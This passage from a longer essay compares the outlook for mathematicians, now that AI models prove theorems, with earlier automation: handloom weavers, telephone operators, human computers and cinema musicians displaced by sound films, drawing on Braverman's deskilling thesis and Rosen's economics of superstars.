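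These are averages for people whose output varied a great deal, and much of the other evidence comes from inquiries requested by weavers, who had reason to exaggerate their hardship. But the sources agree that weavers' earnings fell. The rate for weaving muslin at Bolton fell clearly after 1800. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. Repairs, loom rent and similar costs took about 5 shillings in 1814 and still took more than 4 in 1833, so what the family had left fell from 47 shillings to less than 8. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income would have bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by 1818–25.

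The power loom cannot explain all of the fall in pay, because in 1820 it still made only a tenth of the cloth. Anyone could take up weaving, and the good years had drawn in far more people than the trade could support at the old rates. Acemoglu and Johnson date the end of the good years to about 1800, and Allen to about 1817. It seems likely that overcrowding started the fall in pay and that the power loom made recovery impossible. In the 1830s weavers reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, where their predecessors had worked four days. The extra cloth must have pushed prices down further.

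Landes thought handloom weavers stayed in the trade out of stubborn independence, and the historian E. P. Thompson described what they gave up by entering a factory. At home the family worked together, ate when it chose and could talk or sing at the loom, while a mill worker was a "hand" under someone else's discipline. Weavers also had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, against 240,000 at handlooms, and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised. Duncan Bythell, who wrote the standard history of the handloom weavers, found that few could leave until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s. Weavers petitioned and protested, without success.

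Factory owners gained most. Richard Arkwright became enormously rich from spinning machinery, though Crompton died poor. Buyers of cotton cloth, many of them abroad, also gained, but clothing was a small part of a working family's spending. The mills eventually employed far more people than the cottages had, about 452,000 by 1862, but they were mostly different people, and their real wages hardly rose between 1820 and 1850. Some earned fairly good money wages. Cottontown, a Lancashire local-history site, reports that a weaver who ran four power looms in 1839 made the equivalent of 17 shillings for a 69-hour week, more than twice what most handloom weavers had earned in the 1820s.

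### Telephone operators

The weavers' figures are totals, so they cannot show what happened to individual weavers or to the children who never took up the trade. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed the equivalent groups in a later case, American telephone operators. Around 1920 operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. This was one of the most common jobs for young women, and a fairly good one. Dial telephones let callers work the switches themselves. AT&T introduced them city by city, and each changeover took a few minutes.

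Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, for reasons that often had little to do with the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. This let Feigenbaum and Gross compare places that had switched with places that had not. They collected the dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper reports, and matched them with the full American censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. To trace women who had changed their names on marriage, they used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They traced about 27,000 operators to the next census and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

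After a city changed over, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, emergencies and other complicated work, and tended to be older and more experienced. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 at the outset were also about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. Former operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation because of the change. These effects would have been larger if so many women had not left the job within ten years anyway.

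Girls who reached working age after the change did much better. AT&T hired from among young, white, American-born women, and the share of that group in work did not measurably fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, and more became restaurant workers, which paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers AT&T no longer wanted.

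The result for the next cohort is less certain than it sounds. The estimated effect on employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is just wide enough to include a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that vanished. Wages could also have risen or fallen by up to 10 per cent without the change showing in the data. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the changeover. So newcomers can adapt when other employers are hiring, but can't count on doing so otherwise.

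### Braverman and deskilling

A worker can also keep a job but lose most of the skilled work in it. Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, described this in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers try to separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers who do the planning can divide a craft into simple steps and hire people with little training for most of them. Braverman took part of the argument from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage, who had pointed out that dividing work saves money even if nobody works faster. A master who hires one craftsman for a whole job pays the craftsman's rate even for the easy parts, which he could give to lower-paid workers. Braverman thought that machinery, under employers' control, carried this process further and also took away workers' power over how they did their jobs.

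The main objection to Braverman is that he followed the trades that declined and paid too little attention to the skilled work that grew elsewhere. A craft can lose its skill while the workforce as a whole becomes more skilled. Acemoglu and Johnson describe something like this after about 1850, when British industry began to need more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Braverman's answer to the objection was that much office work had itself become routine, and that more years of schooling did not prove that jobs required more skill. Both sides can be right about different trades, so his thesis works better as a description of what can happen to a particular job than as a law about all work.

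The weavers fit the deskilling thesis only in part. Women and children at power looms did replace adult men, but plain weaving had never been hard to learn, so most weavers lost good pay and control of their own time rather than a rare skill. The thesis fits mathematics better on planning than on skill. OpenAI chose the problems for its October release and then invited mathematicians to make sense of the answers. But verifying and simplifying a proof in number theory takes about as much training as finding one. Mathematics would be deskilled if journals or companies began to hire people without doctorates to check and present proofs, relying on a model and Lean for the expertise.

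### Cheap yarn or power loom?

In 2025, mathematicians who gave small lemmas to a model and assembled the proof themselves were in a position close to that of the weavers of 1790. Machines had made an ingredient plentiful, yarn for the weavers and lemmas for the mathematicians, but people still did the skilled work of turning it into the finished product. For anyone paid to prove clearly stated conjectures, 2026 looks much more like the arrival of the power loom, because models now often do that whole job. But if the finished product is mathematics that people understand and can use, then proofs correspond to the yarn, and the people who read, simplify and explain them correspond to the weavers.

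On that second view, if machines remain poor at explaining proofs and judging which ones matter, and if somebody pays for more of this work as proofs become plentiful, then 2026 resembles the years when cheap yarn raised weavers' wages. Proofs are certainly plentiful after OpenAI's October release, but whether universities or companies will pay for much more explanation is still an open question. The merchants who supplied weavers with yarn also paid them to weave it, whereas referees usually work for nothing. More proofs would not raise wages by themselves, so more telling signs would be new posts for people who explain machine-made results, or departments that compete to hire them.

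The year would resemble the arrival of the power loom if models also did the work of understanding and explaining results, at lower cost than mathematicians. By the autumn they were already doing some of it. When Ben Green arrived at a short proof about Landau–Siegel zeros in conversation with a model, he still chose the questions and judged the answers, rather like a weaver in charge of two looms. Models would replace mathematicians in this work if readers went straight to a model for an explanation and found that a mathematician's version added nothing.

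The interval between the two stages could be much shorter in mathematics than it was in cotton. Inventors could not turn the spinning mule into a weaving machine, so they had to build a separate one. Even after Horrocks made his loom profitable, it was about thirty years before power looms wove half of Britain's cotton. The models that find proofs can also write them up, simplify them and answer questions about them, so progress in one task tends to bring progress in the others. Models also spread more easily than looms. A mill with 100 power looms cost about £4,500 to build, while a mathematics department can start using a new model on the day it is released.

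Low pay kept the linen weavers of Ulster in work for some extra years, but it probably won't do the same for mathematicians. The power loom was built to save on weavers' wages, so it had to cost less than they did. AI companies make general systems for a huge market, not to save on mathematicians' salaries, and get theorem-proving along with everything else. The October results already cost far less each than a postdoc's annual salary.

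Mathematicians would also be affected differently, because a tenured professor has a salary and a permanent post, whereas merchants could cut a weaver's rate from one piece of cloth to the next and AT&T could close a switchboard overnight. Universities would find it easiest to hire fewer new people. The telephone study suggests that people who have not yet chosen a career can adapt by training for something else. A doctoral student with five years of specialised work is in a worse position, closer to that of the operators over 25. Weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still rising, so a fall in the total number of mathematicians would be a late sign of trouble. Shorter contracts and less research time in temporary posts would probably come sooner.

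## What happened to the people who calculated by hand?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, for employers such as observatories, insurance companies and armies. Electronic machines took over this part of mathematics between the 1940s and the 1980s. The occupation of *human computer* disappeared, while research mathematics grew. Mathematicians can find this reassuring or worrying, depending on whether they now resemble the research mathematicians of that period or the human computers.

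### Logarithms made like pins

In 1791 France's revolutionary government put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of a new office, the Bureau du Cadastre, which was supposed to survey the country's land so that the state could tax it. Two years later he assigned many of its staff to produce an enormous set of logarithm tables. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a navigator could multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm was the sum. France had decided to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so it needed new trigonometric tables. De Prony had read Adam Smith on how pin makers divide up their work, and as Daston recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, he decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

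Clerks who calculated tables by hand needed a method that anyone could follow. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 show how it worked. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. A clerk who knows only the starting number 1, the first gap 3 and the increase of 2 can continue the table indefinitely by adding. The second square is 1 + 3 = 4, the next gap is 3 + 2 = 5, and so the third square is 4 + 5 = 9. With logarithms the increase is never exactly constant, but if one takes gaps between the gaps several times over, the result hardly changes over a short stretch of the table. Small errors still build up, so somebody has to calculate fresh starting values at intervals. According to Peaucelle's *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012), mathematicians worked out every two-hundredth value in full, a thousand of them for the logarithms of the numbers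 up to 200,000, and clerks filled in the rest.

De Prony's staff had three tiers. In his description of the tables, four or five mathematicians of great merit chose the formulas, and seven or eight people who knew analysis turned these into starting numbers. Below them, Daston writes, seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic each did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day. De Prony claimed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes.

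De Prony seems to have exaggerated the number of workers and their accuracy. Peaucelle found in the archives that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators did the first calculation, which took nine months and ended in March 1795. It contained so many errors, often a wrongly carried digit, that de Prony had the whole table calculated again and the two versions compared. This took two and a half years and occupied 45 of the bureau's 75 employees. By the time the figures were right, he had lost his supporters in the government, and nobody printed the tables in full. The bureau dismissed 31 people in 1797 during a financial crisis, and Napoleon closed it in 1802. At the start of 1796, a calculator there had earned 3,750 francs a year and de Prony 12,000.

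The staff did all this with quill pens and no machines. But Charles Babbage, whose argument that dividing labour makes it cheaper was later taken up by Braverman, thought that if people could do sums so mechanically, a machine could do them too. He designed one but never finished it. Daston thinks historians have paid too much attention to the bottom tier and too little to the middle one, which broke a difficult formula into thousands of simple steps. That skill became more valuable whenever an employer brought in cheaper workers or better machines, and it eventually turned into computer programming.

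### Cheaper computers

Navigators also needed the *Nautical Almanac*, a British government publication that predicted the positions of the Moon and planets. From 1767 the Astronomer Royal, who directed the observatory at Greenwich, employed people to calculate it at home, much as merchants employed weavers. Each received printed forms and instructions and returned a month of predictions. A second person repeated the calculation and a third compared the two. In 1831 the government moved the work to an office in London, and only one of the home workers, a former miner called William Dunkin, moved with it. He regretted the loss of his home and independence for the rest of his life. For a few people, calculating was the first step in a scientific career. Dunkin's son Edwin started as a computer at Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, working from eight in the morning to eight at night, and eventually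 became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

Inventors had been building calculating machines since the seventeenth century, but reliable ones spread only after about 1870. They reached the *Almanac* around 1930, when its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted to rent a machine that read punched cards. He estimated that calculating the Moon's positions this way would cost £607, against £500 a year by the old method. The estimate included £234 in wages for the women who would run the machine, or about £6.50 a month each.

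Comrie expected to save money in the long run, partly by changing whom he employed. He wanted to replace what he called "the old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms", many of whom worked at home, and he hired about half a dozen unmarried women to operate machines under supervision in one noisy office. Previously one man with a degree, W. F. Doaken, could prepare the table of the Moon's transits for the printer in four or five months. Now six or seven people shared the table, following 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing their work took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole effort. The new arrangement was still at least a fifth cheaper. Braverman's account of deskilling fits this office better than it fits the weavers, because Comrie divided a job that one educated person had done from start to finish and kept the planning for himself.

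### What became of the human computers

By then most computers were women, mainly because employers could pay them less. At the Harvard College Observatory, where women had analysed observations since the 1870s, a few, such as Annie Jump Cannon and Henrietta Leavitt, became distinguished astronomers. Most never rose above the rank of computer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026).

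In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, set up the largest computing office, the Mathematical Tables Project, in New York. At its peak it employed 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians. Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell and had been keeping the books of a hat shop. David Grier, who wrote the history *When Computers Were Human*, describes her work in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, published by the Mathematical Association of America.

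Blanch had to arrange difficult calculations for people with little schooling. *Prehistory*, a history page from NIST, the American standards institute, says that most of them only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. They didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and anyone with one of each should hand the sheet to another group. An NSA history notes that desk calculators were common by then, but the project mostly used pencils because it had to employ as many people as possible. Blanch had learned that people who repeat a calculation by the same method tend to make the same mistakes, so she checked the tables by repeatedly taking the differences between neighboring entries, as in de Prony's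 method, until a wrong entry stood out as a jump.

Scientists mostly looked down on the project. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that mathematicians are successful people and the poor are not, so the poor cannot be scientists. He guessed that the money feeding 450 workers' families could support about thirty mathematics students. The agency stopped funding the project in 1943, and a smaller staff continued with military work until automatic machines began to overtake them after the war. Blanch became a senior scientist for the Air Force. Several of her colleagues from the project wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), which sold over a million copies and helped people calculate by hand for another twenty years.

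The war also produced the first direct replacement. American gunners needed tables showing where a shell would land, and calculating a single trajectory by hand took 30 to 40 hours. The historian Jennifer Light (1999) writes in *When Computers Were Women* that nearly two hundred young women did these calculations, and that the army chose six of them to program the ENIAC, the electronic computer intended to automate the work. The six set its switches and connected its cables for each problem, and worked out techniques that became basic to programming. Wartime articles praised the women but classed their occupations as subprofessional.

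The best-documented careers are those at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, run by NASA's predecessor and later by NASA. It hired five women as computers in 1935 and hundreds more over the next thirty years, most of them with degrees in mathematics or another subject, according to McLennan and Gainer (2012). They read measurements from wind tunnels and test flights, did the calculations and drew the graphs, which freed engineers for other work. The pay was good compared with that of other jobs open to them. Dorothy Vaughan, who had been a schoolteacher, more than doubled her salary when she moved there during the Second World War. In the mid-1950s her colleague Kathleen Wicker was assigned to an electronic computer and hardly knew what one was. "I thought it was a woman," she recalled in an interview that the National Women's History Museum quotes.

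Vaughan led a unit of Black women, whom Virginia's laws required to work separately, until NASA merged it into a desegregated division in 1958. She lost her management post in the merger, but learned the programming language Fortran, helped other women become programmers and worked until 1971. Katherine Johnson checked the electronic computer's figures for John Glenn's flight around the Earth, because astronauts did not yet trust the machine, and retired in 1986. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, human computers also learned to program. Around 1970 the laboratory replaced the job title "computer" with "engineer" and began requiring new recruits to have an engineering degree. Existing staff could stay, but women could no longer enter the same way on mathematical ability alone. The supervisor Helen Ling got around this by hiring women without the degree as programmers and urging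 them to study for it.

These are mostly stories of people who did well. Many employers did not keep the records of ordinary human computers, or have not digitised them, so it is hard to know how many of the rest found comparable work. The slow transition certainly helped. Teams of human computers remained common until the 1980s because there were too few electronic machines, so people had up to forty years to retrain or retire, whereas AT&T could automate a city's telephones in a few minutes.

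### Why mathematicians kept their jobs

Research mathematicians had little to fear from these machines because they had long since stopped regarding calculation as their real work. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers told stories about the young Leonhard Euler's or Carl Friedrich Gauss's mental arithmetic as early signs of genius. By the 1890s psychologists insisted that great mathematicians were rarely great calculators. One, Alfred Binet, tested a calculating prodigy against four cashiers from a Paris department store. The prodigy won with long numbers, but the best cashier beat him at multiplying small ones. Lightning calculators were by then a music-hall act. In 1945 no university chose its mathematics professors for their speed at sums, so faster machines did not change how they earned their posts.

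Mathematicians had also found ways to avoid calculating. Venkatesh remarks in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that intricate calculation can feel like manual work, as if the thinking happened in the hand and on the paper instead of in the mind. Mathematicians replaced much of it with concepts, which condense a long calculation into an idea that a person can hold in mind and explain to others. People sometimes sum up this preference with the nineteenth-century mathematician Dirichlet's phrase about putting thought in place of calculation. Venkatesh points out that Dirichlet was more careful, since he used the phrase in a eulogy for Carl Jacobi while praising Jacobi's skill in fields where calculation still had its place.

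Venkatesh also gives an example of what was lost in the change. Around 1900 Heinrich Weber, who calculated by hand, used a somewhat awkward set of functions instead of the more elegant function that is now standard in textbooks, because the awkward ones gave simpler numbers. In one case Weber's number solves a cubic equation with no coefficient larger than 2, while the number from the standard function solves one with a fifteen-digit coefficient. In 1952 a schoolteacher, Kurt Heegner, used Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss's, but mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death. Weber's work contained some imprecise statements and Heegner was an outsider, but Venkatesh suspects the proof was also disregarded because this explicit style had gone out of fashion.

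When calculation became easier, mathematicians used it to find new questions. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer studied equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 on EDSAC 2, a Cambridge University computer with five kilobytes of memory. They wanted to know how many solutions such an equation has in fractions. This one has infinitely many, including *x* = 3, *y* = 5 (since 25 = 27 − 2) and *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. The similar equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x* has only three, all with *y* = 0. Mathematicians had no general method for telling how plentiful the solutions would be.

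An easier task for a computer is to take a prime number *p*, try every pair of remainders after division by *p*, and count the pairs that satisfy the equation. Equations with more solutions in fractions seemed to have more of these pairs on average, over many primes. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer turned this pattern into a precise conjecture, which later became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. An essay in Boston Review, published before the breakthroughs of 2026, calls it computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics. The essay adds that no mathematician would now state a far-reaching conjecture without first testing it numerically, if possible. Here the machine was a complement in the economists' sense, because easier calculation made people who could ask good questions more useful.

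### Computers enter proof

Machines also began to contribute to proofs in the 1960s and 1970s. Mathematicians had long believed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this using 1,200 hours of computing. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and use the result to colour the original with four. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs five.

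Few people seriously doubted the result, but many disliked the method. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the result as proven meant changing what "proof" means. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could personally understand an argument partly hidden inside a computer. The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin held that a good proof makes us wiser.

In these examples, people devised the argument and the machine checked the cases. A group at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago went further and wrote programs that searched for proofs, based on work by John Robinson, who had pointed out in 1965 that proof steps need to be small only because people have to follow them. One program proved that a single equation is enough to define a *group*, the standard mathematical description of symmetry. Venkatesh reproduces the first three of the proof's roughly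 thirty lines and invites the reader to work out how each leads to the next, which is close to impossible. American mathematicians had published papers on questions of this kind in the early 1900s, but their interest had faded by about 1930. As with calculation, the machine took over work that most mathematicians no longer wanted to do.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson, and more than 100,000 lines of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most respected journal in the field, asked referees to check it. They worked on it for years before giving up, exhausted, and the journal published the proof without full verification.

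In 2003 Hales launched Flyspeck, an international project to remove the doubt by turning the whole argument into a formal proof. It finished eleven years later, nine years ahead of schedule. Hales told *New Scientist* that it no longer mattered whether the referees thought the proof was correct. Georges Gonthier had meanwhile written a formal proof of the four colour theorem. Most mathematicians took little interest in formal proof until about ten years ago, and it remained slow and expensive work for specialists until AI models could do it.

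### Moving up a level

This history supports a reassuring argument that if machines now take over proof search, mathematicians will again move to higher-level work, perhaps choosing questions and building theories. Mathematicians concentrated on concepts and proofs after machines took over calculation, and they decided which cases to check once machines did the checking.

Mathematicians moved up from calculation to proof, but Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that machines may now be doing to proof what they first did to computation. He compares mathematicians, who were trained to prove, to people who spent years learning to multiply large numbers by hand and were then handed a calculator. Universities still use proofs to decide whom to hire, but in 1945 they did not use arithmetic that way. A closer parallel would therefore be a calculating machine that arrived in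 Gauss's youth, when people still took skill at arithmetic as a sign of mathematical talent.

The reassuring argument is also about the wrong people. Mathematicians already worked above the level the electronic computer reached, so they did not move up in response to it. The human computers worked at that level, and their offices had far fewer positions higher up. The table shows the planners and calculators in three of these offices. The Philadelphia row comes from Time's *Azimuth Project*, a report on relief workers who calculated tables for navigators in the late 1930s.

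| Office | Planners | Calculators |
|---|---|---|
| De Prony, by his own account | 11 to 13 | 70 to 80 |
| De Prony's first calculation, from the archives | 8 | 15 |
| Philadelphia navigation tables | 8 | about 250 |
| Mathematical Tables Project at its peak | 12 | 450 |

Even if every planner had left, their jobs would have been enough for at most one in two calculators in de Prony's office and one in 37 in New York. Many human computers were saved by a new occupation, programming. Electronic machines needed instructions for every step, which created a great deal of work for programmers, and people who already knew how to break up a calculation were well placed to do it. AI systems need much less instruction, as Rybin's prompts to ChatGPT showed. Directing them may still become a skilled job, and Runge expects some mathematicians to supervise machines while others look for mathematics beyond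 the machines' reach. But he calls this vision speculative, and it includes no estimate of how many people either role would employ.

Another difficulty with moving up to concepts is that mathematicians invented many of them to save labour, which a machine can save in another way. Venkatesh once helped build an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says he and his co-author would not have made the effort if a machine could have given them the answer. He expects mathematicians to keep needing concepts to talk to each other, and perhaps to machines, though these may not be the concepts they value today.

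## What did recorded music do to musicians, and are mathematicians in the same position?

Electronic machines ended the occupation of human computer, but some people still earn a living by playing instruments, even though anyone with a phone can hear almost any piece at any time. Mathematicians looking for a hopeful precedent therefore often turn to music. They tend to think of concert pianists, and much less often of the cinema pianists who lost their jobs when films gained recorded sound.

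### Musicians in the cinema

In the decades after the Civil War, Americans moved to the cities, where a growing middle class wanted entertainment. Bands, minstrel shows and vaudeville, a touring variety theatre, hired thousands of musicians, including some who were only passably skilled. The work was cleaner, safer and better paid than most. The historian James Kraft describes these years in *Stage to Studio* (1996). In a review of the book, Brooks (1997) found many mistakes in its account of the early record industry but agreed that musicians had enjoyed a golden age. Recorded music, introduced in the 1890s, did them little harm for the next two decades.

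Silent films created more work for musicians, because cinemas needed live music. According to Allegro's *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), about 22,000 musicians played in American cinemas by 1926, a fifth of the musicians' union. A few grand city theatres had orchestras of 50 to 75, but most cinemas had between one and seven players. In American Heritage's *In The Pit*, a pianist recalls starting in 1923 at a small cinema in Brooklyn.

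The first film with a recorded score, *Don Juan*, appeared in August 1926. Talking actors got more attention, but the recorded score let cinemas dismiss the musicians who had accompanied films. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 140 sound machines in the country in August 1927. Sound had reached 1,300 theatres by the start of 1929, and 13,128 of 21,993 two years later.

The union took 2 per cent of its working members' income for a defence fund, so its treasurer knew how many still had theatre jobs. The number fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after that, a loss of about half in two years. (The bureau's article puts the loss at 9,885, but the difference between its own figures is 9,985.) Almost all the losses came in cinemas that showed only films, because theatres that also staged vaudeville still needed an orchestra for it.

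The Depression began in the same years and could have caused some of the losses. To separate its effect from that of sound films, the Bureau of Labor Statistics next studied Washington, where the slump was milder than in other cities of its size and every cinema already had sound. Cinemas for white audiences had dismissed 108 musicians, or 60 per cent of those they employed, and cinemas for Black audiences had dismissed 21, or 91 per cent. Musicians in the city's theatres earned $75 to $90 a week, when a doorman earned about $20, so a cinema could save around $400 a week by dismissing a band of five. British cinema owners were just as eager to be rid of their orchestras, according to *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study of the musicians' union there.

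Projectionists gained from the same machines. Many theatres now needed two licensed operators in place of one man and a boy, and because no show could run without them, they could command high pay. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the industry's disputes in these years, describes how projectionists at one Minneapolis theatre won $150 a week each and a second operator on every shift. The big cinema chains claimed that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than the 10,000 or so that musicians had lost. This seems doubtful, because the projectionists' union, which also covered stagehands, grew by fewer than 8,000 members between 1926 and 1931, and in Washington the number of projectionists hardly changed. In any case, as the bureau noted, the new projectionists were not former musicians.

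*The Birth of the Talkies* retells two cases that the bureau recorded. One musician of 56, who knew no other trade, had found only a few odd engagements and was living on savings that might not last the winter. A pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small cinema had been out of work since October 1930. He had taken a civil-service examination, hoping to become a translator, while his wife earned a little by sewing. The union's president, Joseph Weber, had assured members that the industry would return to live players within a year or so. The union also spent more than $500,000 on an advertising campaign against recorded music, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, but cinemagoers preferred the new films.

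Predictions at the time also went wrong in the other direction, by overstating the losses. The Waipawa Mail (1928), a New Zealand newspaper, carried an estimate that 50,000 more American musicians would soon lose their jobs. *Talkie Victims* (1930), another newspaper report, put the union's membership at 140,000 and said that sound films had thrown most members out of work. Half of the trade did lose its work in two years, but the union's own count of lost theatre jobs was about 10,000.

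Recordings also replaced live musicians outside theatres. Radio stations at first hired musicians to perform live and then increasingly played records, while jukeboxes took over in bars and restaurants. In 1942 the union stopped its members from making records at all. Kraft's history leaves out part-time musicians and symphony orchestras, as H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music* points out, so it cannot show how the whole profession fared.

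### One performance for everyone

*Talkie Victims* also reports that about 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood studios now supplied the music for films and records that theatres across the country replayed 17,000 to 20,000 times. Even if former cinema musicians had filled every studio job, they would have recovered only one in 25 of the jobs lost.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a small advantage in talent brings an enormous advantage in income in some trades. He argued that this happens when customers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one and when a performer can also serve a much larger audience at little extra cost.

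A simplified model shows how the second condition works. Suppose each listener pays in proportion to the quality *q* of the playing, so a pianist who is 10 per cent better can charge 10 per cent more. The cost of reaching *m* listeners is proportional to *m* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is positive and a larger ε means that each additional listener becomes more expensive to reach more quickly. Each pianist adds listeners until reaching one more would cost as much as that listener pays. The audience is then proportional to *q* to the power 1/ε, and the pianist's net income to *q* to the power 1 + 1/ε. The table gives the income of a pianist who is 10 per cent better than a rival, as a multiple of the rival's income.

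| ε | Power of *q* | Better pianist's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.9 times |
| 0.02 | 51 | 129 times |

Pianists who have to travel to every audience are near the top of the table. Recording moves them towards the bottom, because an extra copy of a record costs very little. The second-best pianist then earns a small fraction of what the best one does, though hardly any listeners could tell them apart.

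At the end of 1929 the Fox studio gave George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write the songs for one film, about 48 years' pay for the cinema pianist on $40 a week. But performers did not always get the money. Brooks notes that Edward Easton, the founder of the Columbia record company, died a millionaire, while Charles Prince, who led its studio orchestra for 25 years, worked as a music teacher in his old age. Rosen's argument explains why income gathers around a few recordings, but who keeps that income depends on contracts.

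Live music still pays, but very unevenly. Official American statistics now list roughly 35,000 musicians and singers on employers' payrolls, with a median wage of about $40 an hour. Full-time work at that rate would bring in about $83,000 a year, but few musicians are paid for forty hours a week, and the count leaves out the self-employed. The largest orchestras pay their ordinary players well over $100,000 a year. Most other musicians combine income from teaching, weddings, occasional concerts and work outside music. Pop musicians came to depend on touring as downloads and streaming reduced their income from records, but touring income is concentrated too. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1 per cent of performers took 26 per cent of concert revenue in 1982 and 56 per cent in 2003.

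### Pianists, critics and conservatories

In April 2025, when AI could not yet find whole proofs at research level, Quanta Magazine asked mathematicians what they would do if it learned to, in *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*. Ronen Eldan, who had left the Weizmann Institute for OpenAI, repeated another mathematician's prediction that mathematicians would be like today's pianists, who mostly play other people's compositions and still draw an audience. Mark Kisin of Harvard thought that mathematics might become more like the humanities. He observed that English departments mostly employ people who write about literature rather than people who write it. Mathematicians could likewise analyse machine-made proofs and teach them in seminars.

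By the summer of 2026 the question was no longer hypothetical. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student at the University of Victoria in Canada, wrote *The Dark Night of Mathematics* in reply to the reassurance that even if machines prove everything better, people can still appraise, present and enjoy the proofs, and write their own for fun. Hampshire answers that nobody will pay them to do so. "Mathematicians are paid to prove theorems", he writes, and although they also teach, referee and attend conferences, their employers expect this work to lead to theorems. He suspects that a few established professors might keep their posts and that people at his stage would do mathematics in the evenings.

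Hampshire cares more about losing the experience of discovery, which money could not make up for. He values mathematics for that experience, and finds even textbook theory moving because somebody once discovered it. He borrows Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book, and asks whether authors would still write if somebody could pick out all its masterpieces. He then imagines telling a writer never to write again but to feel free to comment on other people's books. Kisin's literary critic is in much the same position as that writer. Hampshire says he is describing a worst case, not forecasting one.

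Archer (2026), a retired statistician who worked for the drug company GSK, replied on the website UnHerd in August. He is a lifelong piano student and owns several recordings of Bach's two-part and three-part inventions. He will never play them as well as Glenn Gould, and would rather listen to Gould, but he still gets great pleasure from mastering a difficult passage that nobody else will hear. He expects algebra to remain a pleasure in the same way, because he thinks a machine that can do it won't take away the wish to do it or the beauty of a proof.

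Archer saw that Hampshire could dismiss this as talk about a hobby. He answered that people will need to understand what the machines prove, and that only mathematicians will be able to. He added that a doctorate matters mainly for what the student learns in doing it, since few theses are worth rereading after thirty years. His reply about pleasure seems right, since recordings did not stop people learning the piano, and easily produced proofs need not stop anyone doing mathematics. But Archer's pleasure in Bach has never earned him a living, so the case for paid jobs in mathematics has to rest on his argument about understanding alone.

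An essay that circulated in September 2026 offers a third version of the comparison. It says that society has put classical music into the conservatory, and that a small public has decided the ability to perform it is worth preserving. Donors and governments spend a little money on training young players and paying a few of the best to perform in the biggest cities. The essay suggests that mathematics could survive in the same way. This prediction is more sober than Eldan's because it concerns institutions rather than stars, and it implies a much smaller profession.

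Some invented numbers give an idea of how much smaller. Suppose a country supported mathematicians as it might support twenty major orchestras, with 100 permanent posts in each. If people held these posts for 30 years, about 67 would open each year, compared with some two thousand new American doctorates. Graduates who wanted an academic career would have prospects much like those of musicians auditioning for an orchestra.

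### What a recording copies

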